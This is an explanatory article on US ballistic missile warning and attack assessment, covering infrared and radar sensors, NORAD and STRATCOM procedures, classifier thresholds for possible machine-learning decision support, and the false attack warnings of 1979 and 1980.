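# AI decision support in ballistic missile warning and attack assessment

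## What warning sensors see and what an attack assessment must decide

Ballistic missile warning means detecting missile launches and telling a country's leaders, within minutes, what is in flight, where it came from and where it will probably land. The result is an attack assessment, a judgement of whether an attack is under way and, if so, its origin, size, weapons and targets. In North America, this is the job of Integrated Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment (ITW/AA), a US and Canadian system of sensors, processors, links and command centres. ITW/AA is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the larger system through which a president controls nuclear forces. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review, a Pentagon statement of nuclear policy, lists "detection, warning, and attack characterization" as one of five NC3 functions, according to the Atlantic Council's *Modernizing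 Space-Based Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2024).

Computers already filter the sensor data, match reports and predict impact points. Proposals to add machine learning (programs that derive their rules from examples) aim at the same steps. What such programs could contribute depends on what the sensors measure and how many minutes are left. Governments keep much of the detail secret, so most public figures on sensors and timing come from outside analysts using open data.

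### Thirty minutes of flight

A ballistic missile burns its engines for a few minutes after launch, then coasts for the rest of its flight. The boost phase lasts from launch until the engines stop, which is called burnout. In the midcourse phase, the warheads travel through space, possibly among decoys, spent rocket stages and debris. The terminal phase begins when a warhead re-enters the atmosphere. For an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), *Understanding the Indications and Warning Efforts of U.S. Ballistic Missile Defense* (Hensley, Caviness and colleagues, 2015) gives 3 to 5 minutes for boost, up to 20 for midcourse and less than one for terminal flight, with a total under 30 minutes.

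Sources differ on how long the boost phase lasts. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019), a minute-by-minute reconstruction by a former missile launch officer, puts it at 4 to 7 minutes for a Russian missile. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, measure from detection instead of launch and estimate that the remaining burn can be as short as a minute and is no more than about 250 seconds, even for slow liquid-fuelled ICBMs. Adding the minute or so before detection brings that maximum to about 5 minutes, so Blair's upper figure looks long.

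Submarine-launched missiles can arrive much sooner, depending on where the submarine is. Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, calculated that Russian submarine missiles would take about 25 minutes, because Russia did not then keep its submarines near the American coast. American submarines could fire from close to Russia, and their missiles would arrive in about 15 minutes or less. Two US senators, Hart and Goldwater (1980), noted in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that submarine missiles could destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts before the ICBMs arrived. The warning system might therefore be at full strength only for the opening minutes of an attack.

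### Heat: the infrared satellite

The earliest sign of a launch normally comes from overhead persistent infrared (OPIR) satellites, which detect the heat of rocket exhaust. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) gives the best public account of how they work, though it covers an older type, the Defense Support Program (DSP) satellites, which the United States began launching in 1970.

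A DSP satellite sits in geostationary orbit, fixed over one point on the equator, and spins once every 10 seconds. Its telescope sweeps a line of roughly 6,000 detectors across the visible face of the Earth, and each detector records the infrared light from squares about a kilometre wide. The raw data are therefore brightness readings at known positions and times, repeated every 10 seconds, and do not by themselves identify a missile.

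Most of that brightness is sunlight reflected from clouds, land and sea. The designers dealt with it by choosing wavelengths, near 2.7 and 4.3 micrometres, at which water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb light. Reflected sunlight crosses the dense lower atmosphere twice and is mostly absorbed on the way. A rocket's exhaust glows strongly at the same wavelengths, and once the rocket has climbed high enough, there is little air above it to absorb that light. The satellite therefore cannot see the missile until it reaches 10 to 15 kilometres, which takes most slow-moving ICBMs about a minute.

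Onboard electronics then subtract the slowly varying part of the background and send the ground every remaining signal above a preset brightness level, whether or not it comes from a missile. Comparison with the scans taken 10 seconds earlier and later removes many of the false signals, because a missile will usually have moved into another square while a patch of glare will have moved little. Hart and Goldwater explain that analysts on the ground also compare the signature with those of earlier launches. This allows typing, which means identifying the class of missile from its exhaust signature and flight path.

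The satellites detect a missile by the exhaust from its burning fuel, so they can no longer track it after burnout and do not observe its warheads separating. By then they have recorded where the missile started, which way it went and how its flight developed, and computers can project its path from there. Hensley and colleagues report that the newer Space-Based Infrared System satellites are more sensitive and can stare at selected areas as well as scan, but they still detect launches by exhaust.

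### Echoes: the ground radar

A radar transmits radio pulses and times their echoes. The delay gives the distance to an object, the angle of the beam gives its direction, and a series of echoes gives its speed and course. Because the radar relies on echoes of its own pulses, it can track a cold warhead that no longer emits anything an exhaust sensor could detect.

Its handicap is the horizon. Radar beams of this kind travel in nearly straight lines and the Earth curves away beneath them, so a distant missile stays hidden until it has climbed above the line of sight. If R is the Earth's radius (6,371 kilometres) and d the distance along the ground from radar to missile, the missile must reach a height of

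h = R × (1/cos(d/R) − 1),

with the angle d/R in radians, and leaving aside the slight bending of the beam in air. At 1,000 kilometres that is about 80 kilometres of altitude. At 2,000 it is about 330, and at 3,000 nearly 780. An ICBM launched deep inside Russia has therefore burned out and gone well into space before an American radar can pick it up.

A radar closer to the launch site can detect a missile earlier. The United States has upgraded warning radars in Greenland and the United Kingdom as well as in Alaska and California. Russia's radars are much closer to the targets they protect, and Podvig considers this one of the main reasons Russia would get less warning than the United States. Forden and colleagues estimate that Russian satellites would detect an ICBM launched from the American interior tens of minutes before it rose above the horizon of Russian radars.

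The two kinds of sensor also make different mistakes. Sunlight on high cloud can look like a rocket plume to an infrared detector, but radar would find no object there on a ballistic path. In October 1979 an American radar at Mount Hebo picked up an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit and generated a false launch and impact report, according to Hart and Goldwater. An infrared satellite would not have confirmed that report, because a dead rocket has no plume. Warning officers use the term dual phenomenology for the requirement that two sensors relying on different physics, normally infrared and radar, confirm an event.

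### Both sensors on one clock

Blair's reconstruction covers a Russian missile attack on the United States. In it, the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian body, receives the data together with US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for American nuclear forces.

| Minutes after launch | Infrared satellite | Ground radar | Warning teams and leaders |
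|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | No detection yet | Below the horizon | No warning |
| 1 | Detects the exhaust | Below the horizon | Data reach the warning teams |
| 4 | Tracks until burnout, at 4–7 | Below the horizon | NORAD and STRATCOM teams report no, medium or high confidence in a threat |
| 4–9 | Loses the missile | Below the horizon | At medium or high confidence, staff notify the president |
| 9–10 | No signal | Below the horizon | STRATCOM's commander briefs the president on the threat and response options |
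| 10–15 | No signal | Detects the missile in midcourse | Teams confirm an attack; computers update predicted targets |
| 10–17 | No signal | Tracking | The president deliberates |
| 27–30 | No signal | Tracking ends | Warheads detonate |

On these figures, neither kind of sensor detects the missile for a period of 3 to 11 minutes. The president hears the response options during that period, before radar has confirmed anything.

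Podvig's timetable leaves more time than Blair's. He computed trajectories from Russian missile bases and submarine patrol areas to a missile base in Wyoming and found that, in most cases, the United States would have confirmation from both sensors 20 to 25 minutes before the first impact. For a 30-minute flight, confirmation would come 5 to 10 minutes after launch, in time for the briefing. Readers can check Podvig's method but not most of Blair's, though Blair knew the launch procedures first-hand. Neither timetable is official. In both, the early judgements rest on infrared alone, and radar evidence arrives when the response is already under way.

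Without satellites, there would be far less warning time. The early radar network gave about 15 minutes' notice, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified US government records. Even satellites may not give enough warning of a submarine-launched missile. Blair's sequence takes about 17 minutes to reach a presidential order, and a missile with a 15-minute flight would have landed by then.

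### Detection, discrimination and notification

The fullest public statement of what American warning crews must do with these data is a STRATCOM document, Strategic Instruction 534-16, dated September 2011. The Nautilus Institute, a research group, obtained a redacted copy under the Freedom of Information Act, and its director sets out the contents in Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*. (NUDET is short for nuclear detonation.) STRATCOM may have replaced the instruction since, as Hayes acknowledges, but it remains useful for its definitions. It divides warning into three roles:

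- **Detection** is the identification of a real event, such as a missile launch or a nuclear explosion, against background noise and the known satellite population. The instruction gives aurora, solar glare and interference as examples of noise.
- **Discrimination** is the analysis that separates events threatening US interests from events that do not, using characteristics such as location and direction of flight.
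- **Notification** is the transmission of the results to command centres, by computer or by voice, with enough detail to establish who, what, when and where.

A missile launch can be real without being an attack. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands for troop training. The sensors correctly detected the launches, but Hart and Goldwater record that the projected danger area from one missile looked unusual enough for commanders to convene a formal conference on the threat. The difficulty was telling a training launch from an attack, because infrared and radar sensors can track a missile's course but can't determine why it was fired or whether its warhead is nuclear.

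Missile defence engineers use "discrimination" in a different sense. On the Missile Defense Agency's *About Missile Defense* page, it means picking out the lethal object from the countermeasures travelling with it, so that an interceptor can hit the right one. The two tasks therefore need separate names. *Threat discrimination* is separating launches that threaten the defended area from launches that do not. *Object discrimination* is separating warheads from decoys, spent stages and debris. Threat discrimination can begin during boost, from the launch point and heading, but object discrimination has to wait until there are several objects to tell apart, and it relies heavily on high-resolution radar. A program's success at one task does not show that it can do the other.

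### Scores and thresholds

A classifier is a machine-learning program that sorts inputs into categories. Developers build one by adjusting the program until its answers fit the training data, in this case sensor records that people have labelled "launch" or "not a launch". For a new record, the classifier typically produces a score, say between 0 and 1, which is higher the more the record resembles the launches in the training data. A score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean a 90 per cent probability of a launch.

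Somebody has to choose the threshold score above which a record raises an alert. Errors can then be false alarms (alerts without a launch) or missed detections (launches without an alert). Warning crews knew about both long before machine learning. For the regional warning network, SI 534-16 calls releasing an event that did not occur a "false report" and failing to release a real one a "mission failure".

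In an invented example, a classifier scores ten hot spots. The five that are launches score 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40, and the five that are sunlit clouds score 0.70, 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10.

| Threshold | False alarms (clouds above it) | Missed detections (launches below it) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 2 |

No threshold eliminates both false alarms and misses, because the faintest launch scores lower than two of the clouds. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. Reducing both requires scores that better separate launches from clouds, which takes a better sensor, a better classifier or more evidence about the same event. Real attacks are also vastly rarer than sunlit clouds, which further increases the share of alarms that are false.

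Hart and Goldwater described the same trade-off in 1980. The system had to be sensitive enough to miss no launch without overwhelming its operators with irrelevant detections, and they called striking that balance "a continuing problem". SI 534-16 treats the rate of anomalous reports as adjustable but says the potential for them "can never be eliminated".

Gathering more evidence generally takes time. The second DSP scan takes another 10 seconds, and radar confirmation takes minutes. The tolerable delay depends on how the warning will be used, and American doctrine sets different standards for different users. For troops within range of short-flight missiles, the instruction prioritizes speed and allows more false reports, since running to a shelter unnecessarily does little harm. For strategic warning, which goes to the president, it requires information that is timely, accurate, continuous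 and "unambiguous". Hayes objects that real information is normally degraded, and that procedures built on the assumption of unambiguous data are likely to mislead. The objection is fair, because unambiguous warning within minutes requires a threshold that is both strict and quick to trigger, and those aims conflict.

### Assessment and the decision to launch

An attack assessment answers questions of fact. Whether to fire nuclear weapons in response is a separate decision, which in the United States belongs to the president. The term "decision support" can blur this distinction. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, use it both for the ITW/AA algorithms that characterise a threat and for command-centre software that lays out response options and their consequences. They write that neither kind makes launch decisions. But a program that estimates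 how many missiles are coming supports an assessment, while one that ranks possible retaliatory strikes supports the choice of response. Machine learning in missile warning mainly supports assessment.

Hart and Goldwater insisted that trained people judge the data at every step and that only those people can direct action. How much room they have to disagree with the machine depends largely on whether their government keeps the option of launch on warning, which means firing its own missiles after detecting an attack but before the incoming warheads land. Podvig argues that this option leaves leaders little choice but to rely on the warning system. He considers a false warning the hardest kind of nuclear accident to catch, because after a convincing false alarm the officers and the president would go through the same steps, in the same order, as in a real attack. An unauthorised launch or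 a broken component would probably produce events unlike those of a normal attack, and designers can build safeguards around the difference.

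## How NORAD turns sensor reports into an attack assessment

Several crews have to judge whether an infrared signal reflects a real event, rather than a fault, a test or noise, before it can reach the president as a warning. Warning officers call this validation. NORAD's commander makes the final judgement for attacks on North America and warns the US and Canadian governments.

Much of the public detail comes from SI 534-16, the redacted 2011 instruction that Hayes analyses, and from an earlier directive on regional warning, USSTRATCOM's *Theater Event Systems (TES) Architecture and Operations* (2004). STRATCOM measures how long reports take to reach their users, but those measures are redacted, so the times in the table come from the reconstructions by Blair and Podvig, which differ on radar.

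| Step | What machines do | What people decide | Time after an ICBM launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared detection | The satellite sends bright spots to a ground station | Crews choose where the steerable sensors look | About 1 minute |
| Processing at Buckley | Software combines the satellites' data into an event report | The crew judges whether the event is valid | Not public |
| Release | The network carries the report to its users | An operator releases the report or holds it back | Not public |
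| Correlation and first judgement | Computers match reports and delete duplicates | Duty officers question the sensor sites and judge the threat | About 4 minutes (Blair) |
| Radar confirmation | The radar tracks the missile and predicts its impact | The operator states confidence in the report | 5–10 minutes (Podvig) or 10–15 (Blair) |
| NORAD's assessment | Displays show the combined picture | The commander decides whether North America faces a threat | Begins before radar confirmation |
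| Conferences | Voice circuits link the command posts | Officers end the call or bring in more senior people | First call begins on the first indications |

### Units and radars since 2011

SI 534-16 predates both the US Space Force and the present US Space Command. Space Operations Command's 2022 Space Force directive, *Space Warning Squadrons*, assigns the same work to new units.

| | 2011 | December 2022 |
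|---|---|---|
| Satellite crews at Buckley, Colorado | Air Force, 460th Space Wing | Space Force, Space Delta 4 |
| Command responsible for the warning units | STRATCOM | US Space Command |
| Radars at Cape Cod and at Clear, Alaska | AN/FPS-123, an older model | AN/FPS-132, the upgraded model |
| Radars at Beale, California; Thule (now Pituffik), Greenland; and Fylingdales, UK | Upgraded model | Upgraded model |
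| Radar at Cavalier, North Dakota | AN/FPQ-16 | AN/FPQ-16 |
| Mobile ground stations | Mobile Ground System | Same, with a replacement on the way |

Hayes cites an April 2025 Space Force announcement that the service had accepted the mobile replacement for operations. The list of warning radars has also lost Cobra Dane, on an island at the western end of Alaska. Hart and Goldwater counted it among the warning sensors in 1980, but the 2022 directive excludes it from the missile warning mission and assigns it to missile defence, space tracking and technical intelligence. The directive also assigns the Long Range Discrimination Radar, a newer radar at Clear, to missile defence and space tracking. A powerful radar can therefore track a missile without being one of the sensors that officially confirm an attack.

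### From a hot spot to a released report

Relay stations in the Pacific and Europe pass satellite data to the Mission Control Station at Buckley, where the 2nd Space Warning Squadron works. The station receives data from three types of infrared sensor. Each geostationary satellite in the Space-Based Infrared System carries two sensors, one of which crews can point at chosen areas. The older DSP satellites each have a single sensor that crews can't redirect. Other sensors travel in long elliptical orbits and watch part of the Earth for part of the time.

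The software at Buckley, which the Space Force is replacing under a programme called FORGE, combines these feeds into event reports. Its estimates are much better when two satellites see the same missile. One satellite measures only the direction to the missile, so the software has to assume a height to calculate a position. For a launch at 55 degrees north, a geostationary satellite on the same longitude is about 27 degrees above the horizon, so an error of 10 kilometres in the assumed height shifts the estimated position by 10/tan 27°, or nearly 20 kilometres. A second satellite provides a second line of sight, and the missile is where the two lines cross.

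SI 534-16 calls this stereo coverage, and its regional warning network can rate an area green, the top grade, only if stereo covers all of it. Stereo coverage can also remove some false signals, since sunlight that glints towards one satellite often misses the other. But it is not dual phenomenology, because both sensors detect infrared light.

The grade for each area also depends on ground equipment. Each station rates its sensors, processors and communications separately, and its overall grade is the worst of the three. If a change in that grade lasts more than two minutes, or looks likely to, the station must report the outage, its cause and the expected time of repair.

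Once the software has produced an event report, a person decides whether to send it. The 2004 directive requires crews to review each report for validity before release, using criteria that STRATCOM derived from past launches and described as general guidelines. In peacetime, operators on the regional network must then take two actions to release the message, such as pressing the release button twice. Hayes points out that this "two-action release" differs from the two-person rule, which requires a second person to agree. It guards against accidental release, but not against an operator misreading the data. In a crisis or war, the site commander may reduce the requirement to a single action.

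### Matching reports and checking the schedule

Buckley and the radar sites send reports to Space Command's Missile Warning Center and NORAD's command centre. In 2011, a NORAD section called the Missile and Space Domain was responsible for determining the characteristics of an attack, correlating the reports (working out which ones described the same event) and sending recommendations to NORAD's commander, STRATCOM and the Pentagon's National Military Command Center.

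Computers handle part of this process. The system sends each message twice, over a fast link that might not survive an attack and over a slower, survivable one. Software at the correlation centre keeps the first copy and deletes the second so that one missile does not appear as two.

Deciding whether a detected missile is a threat requires more context. SI 534-16 defines a missile threat as any missile event that could endanger North America, the area within 100 nautical miles of its coast, Hawaii, US forces, allies or national security interests. Pre-planned US and Canadian launches form a separate class. Crews sort domestic and cooperative launches in advance by whether the sensors will probably detect them and whether they could become reportable events. Crews can therefore use the schedule to explain a rocket that the sensors have detected, which they could not do with more sensitive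 detection alone.

Meanwhile, NORAD's command director, who leads the shift, contacts the sensor sites, according to the Air & Space Forces Association's *Defensive Watch* (1985), an article by a serving Air Force officer. The crew at a site may know of a fault or a test that does not show on NORAD's screens.

Other command posts could make their own comparison. In 1980 the satellites and the coastal radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles sent their data directly to all four major posts: NORAD, Strategic Air Command (the bomber and missile command that preceded STRATCOM), the National Military Command Center and its alternate site. NORAD also sent its own analysis to the other three, so their officers had two separate computations of a submarine missile attack. For the remaining sensors, they had only NORAD's analysis.

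### Radar confirmation and coverage ratings

Geography determines the order in which radar evidence arrives. Hart and Goldwater expected the coastal radars to detect submarine missiles within minutes of launch, the northern radars to detect ICBMs several minutes later, and the North Dakota radar to detect ICBMs only near the end of their flight. The coastal radars automatically reported the type of object, the launch time, and the predicted time and place of impact. Their operators added how confident they were that the report was valid.

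The absence of a radar report is also evidence, but its weight depends on how much area the radars cover. SI 534-16 rates an infrared, radar or nuclear-detonation detection system red if it covers less than 25 per cent of a defined threat area, yellow from 25 to 74.9 per cent, and green at 75 per cent or more. Warning coverage, the ability to detect a launch by both infrared and radar, depends on the ratings of those two systems.

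These percentages can be used to update the odds that a reported missile is real. Suppose that a real missile is equally likely to come from anywhere in the threat area, and that radar detects every missile within the fraction of that area it covers, c. If the infrared report is false, radar will detect nothing, and if it is true, radar will still detect nothing with probability 1 − c. When radar detects nothing, officers should therefore multiply the odds that the missile is real by 1 − c.

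Suppose the infrared report alone implies a 50 per cent chance that the missile is real. With 75 per cent radar coverage, the bottom of the green band, the absence of a radar track lowers that chance to 20 per cent. With 25 per cent coverage, it lowers the chance only to 43 per cent. A missing track can therefore leave considerable doubt even when coverage is rated green, and it is very weak evidence when the rating is nearly red. The example is simplified, and SI 534-16 does not prescribe this calculation, but software that combines sensor reports needs some equivalent. If it gives a missing track the same weight everywhere, it will dismiss real missiles where coverage is poor.

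A positive radar report can raise the odds of a real attack far more, provided the two sensors' errors are independent. Using sensors that rely on different physics doesn't protect against errors introduced after the sensors have reported. Such errors caused the false attack warnings of November 1979 and June 1980. In 1979, simulated data got into NORAD's computers, and in 1980, a chip was faulty in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages to other command posts.

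### What "confidence" means in a report

Officers report their confidence in two different judgements. The radar operator in *Defensive Watch* reports confidence in the validity of one site's data. In Blair's reconstruction, the NORAD and STRATCOM teams report no, medium or high confidence in a threat to North America, so they must weigh the data from all the sensors and what they know about the political situation. A radar crew could therefore be certain of its track while NORAD remained unsure whether the launch was an attack.

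Blair's three grades are the most specific public account, but no public official document appears to define the evidence each grade requires. Under SI 534-16, commanders must assess every nuclear detonation separately, even if they have already assessed earlier missile events or detonations as "YES". At least one part of the formal assessment is therefore a yes-or-no judgment.

None of these grades is known to correspond to a probability. A crew that reports "high confidence" might be right 99 times in 100 or nine times in 10, and outsiders have no record to check this against. That complicates any plan to supplement the grades with a machine's confidence score, because designers would have to decide what score counts as "medium" when the term has no published numerical meaning.

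### The three warning conferences

A warning conference is a formal call among command centres to judge a warning. Hart and Goldwater describe three levels.

A Missile Display Conference brings together the duty officers of the four command posts. The National Military Command Center starts it while NORAD's command director is still contacting the sensor sites, and the director then tells the others whether the launch threatens North America. These calls were routine. There were more than 1,600 in 1979, and some concerned only a change in a sensor's position or configuration. The conference ends when NORAD's commander judges that the data show whether there is a threat.

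If a threat remains possible, officers convene a Threat Assessment Conference, which brings in senior people such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking officer. Participants determine the nature of the threat and can direct early steps to help forces survive, such as preparing aircraft for take-off. These steps begin before anyone has established that the warning is real, but they do not authorise an attack.

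If the threat persists, all senior personnel, including the president, join a Missile Attack Conference. No such conference had taken place by October 1980.

The conference names have since changed. The 2004 directive refers to a Missile Event Conference, and SI 534-16 refers to National Event and National Threat conferences. Judging only by their names, these appear to be successors to the first two levels. The present arrangements for bringing in the president may differ from those of 1980.

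Hart and Goldwater wanted the people who decide whether the country is under attack to remain separate from those who direct the response. They acknowledged that they had reached this conclusion by intuition and that it had little formal study behind it. The 2011 instruction keeps the two roles separate in normal conditions, since NORAD assesses attacks on North America and STRATCOM is responsible for nuclear forces. But if the command responsible for an assessment cannot provide one, STRATCOM's commander does so instead. The separation could therefore disappear in a damaging attack, when an independent judgement would be hardest to replace.

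### One sensor or two

Saltini and colleagues write that the US system triggers an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems detect a potential threat. In Hart and Goldwater's account, by contrast, satellites trigger the process, and the command posts begin a formal conference on any indication of a real threat or "even ambiguous data".

The two accounts can be reconciled if "alert" means a confirmed warning of attack. *Defensive Watch* says that satellites usually give the first indication, and that "no significant action" follows until another source verifies it. The 2022 directive is consistent with that reading. It warns that satellite outputs "cannot, by themselves, provide unambiguous strategic warning", and describes the satellites and ground radars as separate systems that both help confirm an attack.

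The process still seems to start with a single sensor's report, as it did in the 1980s. Under the 2004 directive, NORAD's command centre asks the Pentagon to open a Missile Event Conference while the first regional report, normally an infrared one, is still under discussion. In Blair's sequence from 2019, staff notify the president before any radar has detected the missile. The primer's sentence has no reference of its own, and it is wrong if it means officers must wait for a second sensor before convening a conference.

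Dual phenomenology is also not an absolute requirement. *Defensive Watch* makes an exception for "early, substantial single-source evidence", without specifying how much evidence is substantial. The National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980* records that in October 1979 a mistake by one sensor, the Mount Hebo radar, led officers to convene a Threat Assessment Conference, the second level. On the public evidence, officers apply the two-sensor requirement before they call a warning unambiguous, but it does not appear to prevent them from escalating on one sensor.

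### Why regional warning accepts more false reports

Troops within reach of short-range missiles cannot wait for a warning to meet the same standard. Over a distance d short enough to ignore the Earth's curvature, a missile on the lowest-energy path lands roughly √(2d/g) after its engine stops, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For 300 kilometres, about the range of a Scud-B, this is a little over four minutes. Waiting several minutes for radar confirmation would use up most of the time troops have to take shelter.

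SI 534-16 calls the regional preference for speed over certainty "assured" warning. The reasoning can be put as a threshold. If p is the probability that an event is real, reporting it is worthwhile when

p > F / (F + M),

where F is the cost of a false report and M the cost of a missed missile. If failing to warn troops is 99 times as costly as sending them to shelter for nothing, crews should report anything with more than a 1 per cent chance of being real. For strategic warning, F includes the possibility of starting a nuclear war by mistake. If F and M were equal, the threshold would be 50 per cent, and anyone who considers a mistaken nuclear launch worse than a late warning would put it higher. The numbers are invented, but they show why the same evidence can justify a report to a regional base and not to the president.

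Regional reports travel through the Theater Event System, which is formally separate from ITW/AA. Its stations include Buckley and the Joint Tactical Ground Stations, transportable units that receive satellite data directly. In 2011 these units operated in Germany, Qatar, South Korea and Japan. The first station to detect a launch opens a voice call and announces the country of origin, whether there is one missile or several, and the areas at risk. After users have heard this report, the Missile Warning Center asks the other stations whether they agree, discounts invalid information and gives a corrected summary.

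Both systems use the same satellites and the Mission Control Station at Buckley, which sends regional data over one network and strategic data over the other. Hayes warns that a fault, poor data or a cyber attack there could affect both. He also argues that loosely linked regional commands once helped to contain local errors, but a centralised system could spread and amplify them within seconds. He gives no case of a regional error spreading this way, but the shared equipment makes it a reasonable concern.

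### The official classes of error

Besides false reports and mission failures, SI 534-16 lists two other kinds of reporting error for the regional network.

| Error | Definition | Required correction |
|---|---|---|
| False report | A released report that failed the release criteria, or whose event did not occur | Send a cancellation and announce it by voice |
| Mission failure | An event that met the criteria but that the operator did not release | None listed |
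| Double release | One valid event that a station released under two track numbers | Cancel one report and confirm the valid missile by voice |
| Mistyping | A final report that puts the event in the wrong category | Correct the report, reopen the voice call and explain a known cause in the daily report |

The two documents define a false report differently. In 2004 an event had to fail the release criteria and not have occurred, but SI 534-16 replaced "and" with "or". This may have been only a drafting correction, but it changes how the most convincing errors are classified. A patch of glare that met every criterion would count as a false report under the 2011 wording but not under the 2004 definition.

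Mistyping, or assigning a missile to the wrong category, is the regional warning error most likely to spread into strategic warning. SI 534-16 gives the example of reporting a theatre missile as a "CEW" (combined early warning) event, or the reverse. The instruction calls correct typing critical because the type prompts actions at both operational and strategic levels. A regional crew working under the looser standard could therefore trigger a strategic response by putting a real missile in the wrong category.

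Testing a machine-learning system for the four classes of error requires different measurements. Counts of false alarms and missed launches cover the first two. Double releases depend on whether the software identifies two tracks as one missile, and mistyping depends on how it categorises real missiles. A program could separate launches from clouds well and still make either of the last two errors more common.

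If equipment causes an error, the station must stop releasing false data and, if necessary, disable its dissemination system. Disabling the system protects users from false data but also blocks genuine warnings from that station until someone repairs the fault.

### When the machines fail

STRATCOM also planned for much larger breakdowns. SI 534-16 distinguishes survivable parts of the warning system, which keep working until an attack physically destroys them, from endurable parts, which should continue through every phase of a nuclear war with gradually declining performance. Two fixed satellite ground sites can run in parallel, with one as the prime site. Mobile stations can receive data directly from the satellites if the fixed sites are gone.

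If both the main station at Buckley and its survivable counterpart lose the ability to process and send strategic warnings, a contingency mission takes over, with its own rules for release, typing and voice reports. Redactions conceal how it works. Hayes suggests that it may involve "walkers". The term probably refers to a type of infrared signal, because the 2004 directive mentions "Slow Walker" alongside infrared events such as fires and explosions, and Hayes's notes describe a "Fast Walker" project that used satellite detections of Soviet bombers. Hayes instead takes walkers to be officers who move between consoles to collect and reconcile information.

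If data lines or the computers at NORAD's Cheyenne Mountain complex stop working, the documented fallback is "voice tell", in which sensor crews read their event data aloud to the Missile Warning Center in a prescribed format. This bypasses the failed computers but limits reporting to the speed of speech. Hayes, citing a 2025 video about the base, reports six to 20 missiles in a quiet shift at Buckley. Recent wars have produced hundreds in a day.

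## The false attack warnings of November 1979 and June 1980

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's displays showed a mass Soviet missile attack on North America because a simulated attack had got into the live warning system. The computers automatically passed it on to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. Seven months later, a faulty chip in NORAD's communications equipment produced three more false warnings in ten days. The sensors had detected no attack in any of these incidents.

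### A simulated attack on live displays

Defence Secretary Harold Brown explained the November incident to President Carter in a report attached to William Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Odom was military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser.

According to Brown, NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the attack was false, so they began the procedures for a mass raid. The Pentagon convened a Threat Assessment Conference, the second of the three levels of warning conference. Officers at Strategic Air Command (SAC) and the Pentagon received some sensor data directly as well as NORAD's analysis, so they noticed inconsistencies in less than a minute. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles, but its radars were working normally and tracked none, and the infrared satellites had detected no launches. Brown wrote that officials conclusively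 judged the threat false less than six minutes after the first alarm.

According to a later summary by the National Security Archive, the screens showed 1,400 missiles, and NORAD concluded eight minutes into the alarm that an attack was under way. The missile counts may be compatible, since Brown's figure covers only submarine missiles, but the two accounts of NORAD's judgement conflict. Brown was also trying to reassure the president, which is a reason for some caution about his figure of six minutes.

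According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters took off in response to the alarm, as did the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, an aircraft from which a president could direct a nuclear war. Neither the president nor the defence secretary was aboard the command post. Kimball (2019) writes in *Arms Control Today* that bomber and missile forces also went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that nobody had activated nuclear-armed aircraft or raised the alert level of any nuclear force.

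The National Security Archive traces the false attack warning of November 1979 to software that was testing NORAD's new computer system, the 427M, and that somehow transferred its simulation to the regular warning display. Newspapers instead reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced. In March 1980 he was still unsure whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

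Before the incident, NORAD had asked for a separate computer for such tests, but the request failed for lack of funds. Brown assured Carter that a new rule had eliminated the risk of a repeat. The rule barred anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without coordinating in advance and warning everyone concerned. The safeguard still relied on people following it. In March 1980, General James Hartinger, NORAD's commander, listed a separate test facility among the major actions still to be taken. The facility eventually cost $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

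The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote secretly to Carter that the alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The Americans replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshal Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet policy, considered the reply insulting. He told colleagues that such false alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

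### Three alarms in ten days

On 28 May 1980, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. At nearly the same time, the display at the Pentagon's alternate command centre showed 9,000. These figures come from *False Missile Alert* (1980), a Department of Defense memo from Brown to Carter. The numbers disappeared so quickly that officers took no alert action, but NORAD began a technical investigation.

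The next alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June and lasted 33 minutes. The timeline below combines Brown's memo, Hart and Goldwater's Senate investigation, and *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper (Budura, 1980). Budura's clock times do not match the hour in the Senate report, so the timeline counts minutes from the first threatening display at SAC.

| Minutes | Event on 3 June 1980 |
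|---|---|
| −4 | The Pentagon's display briefly shows missiles that do not threaten North America |
| 0 | SAC's display shows two submarine-launched missiles, and within seconds 200. SAC telephones NORAD, which has no sign of a launch |
| 2 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines. The display clears, and the crews shut down their engines but stay aboard |
| 6 | SAC's display shows 2,020 ICBMs, supposedly reported by the northern radars |
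| 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon convenes a Missile Display Conference, the lowest level. NORAD's command director judges the data false. The Pentagon's display then shows 220 ICBMs, all of which have supposedly landed |
| 24 | The Pentagon raises the call to a Threat Assessment Conference |
| 26 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
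| 28–29 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 32 | The conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

According to a Pentagon fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated after Carter had read it, the president's airborne command post also taxied into position for take-off before the senior watch officer ordered it to hold. By then the submarine missiles had disappeared from the Pentagon's display.

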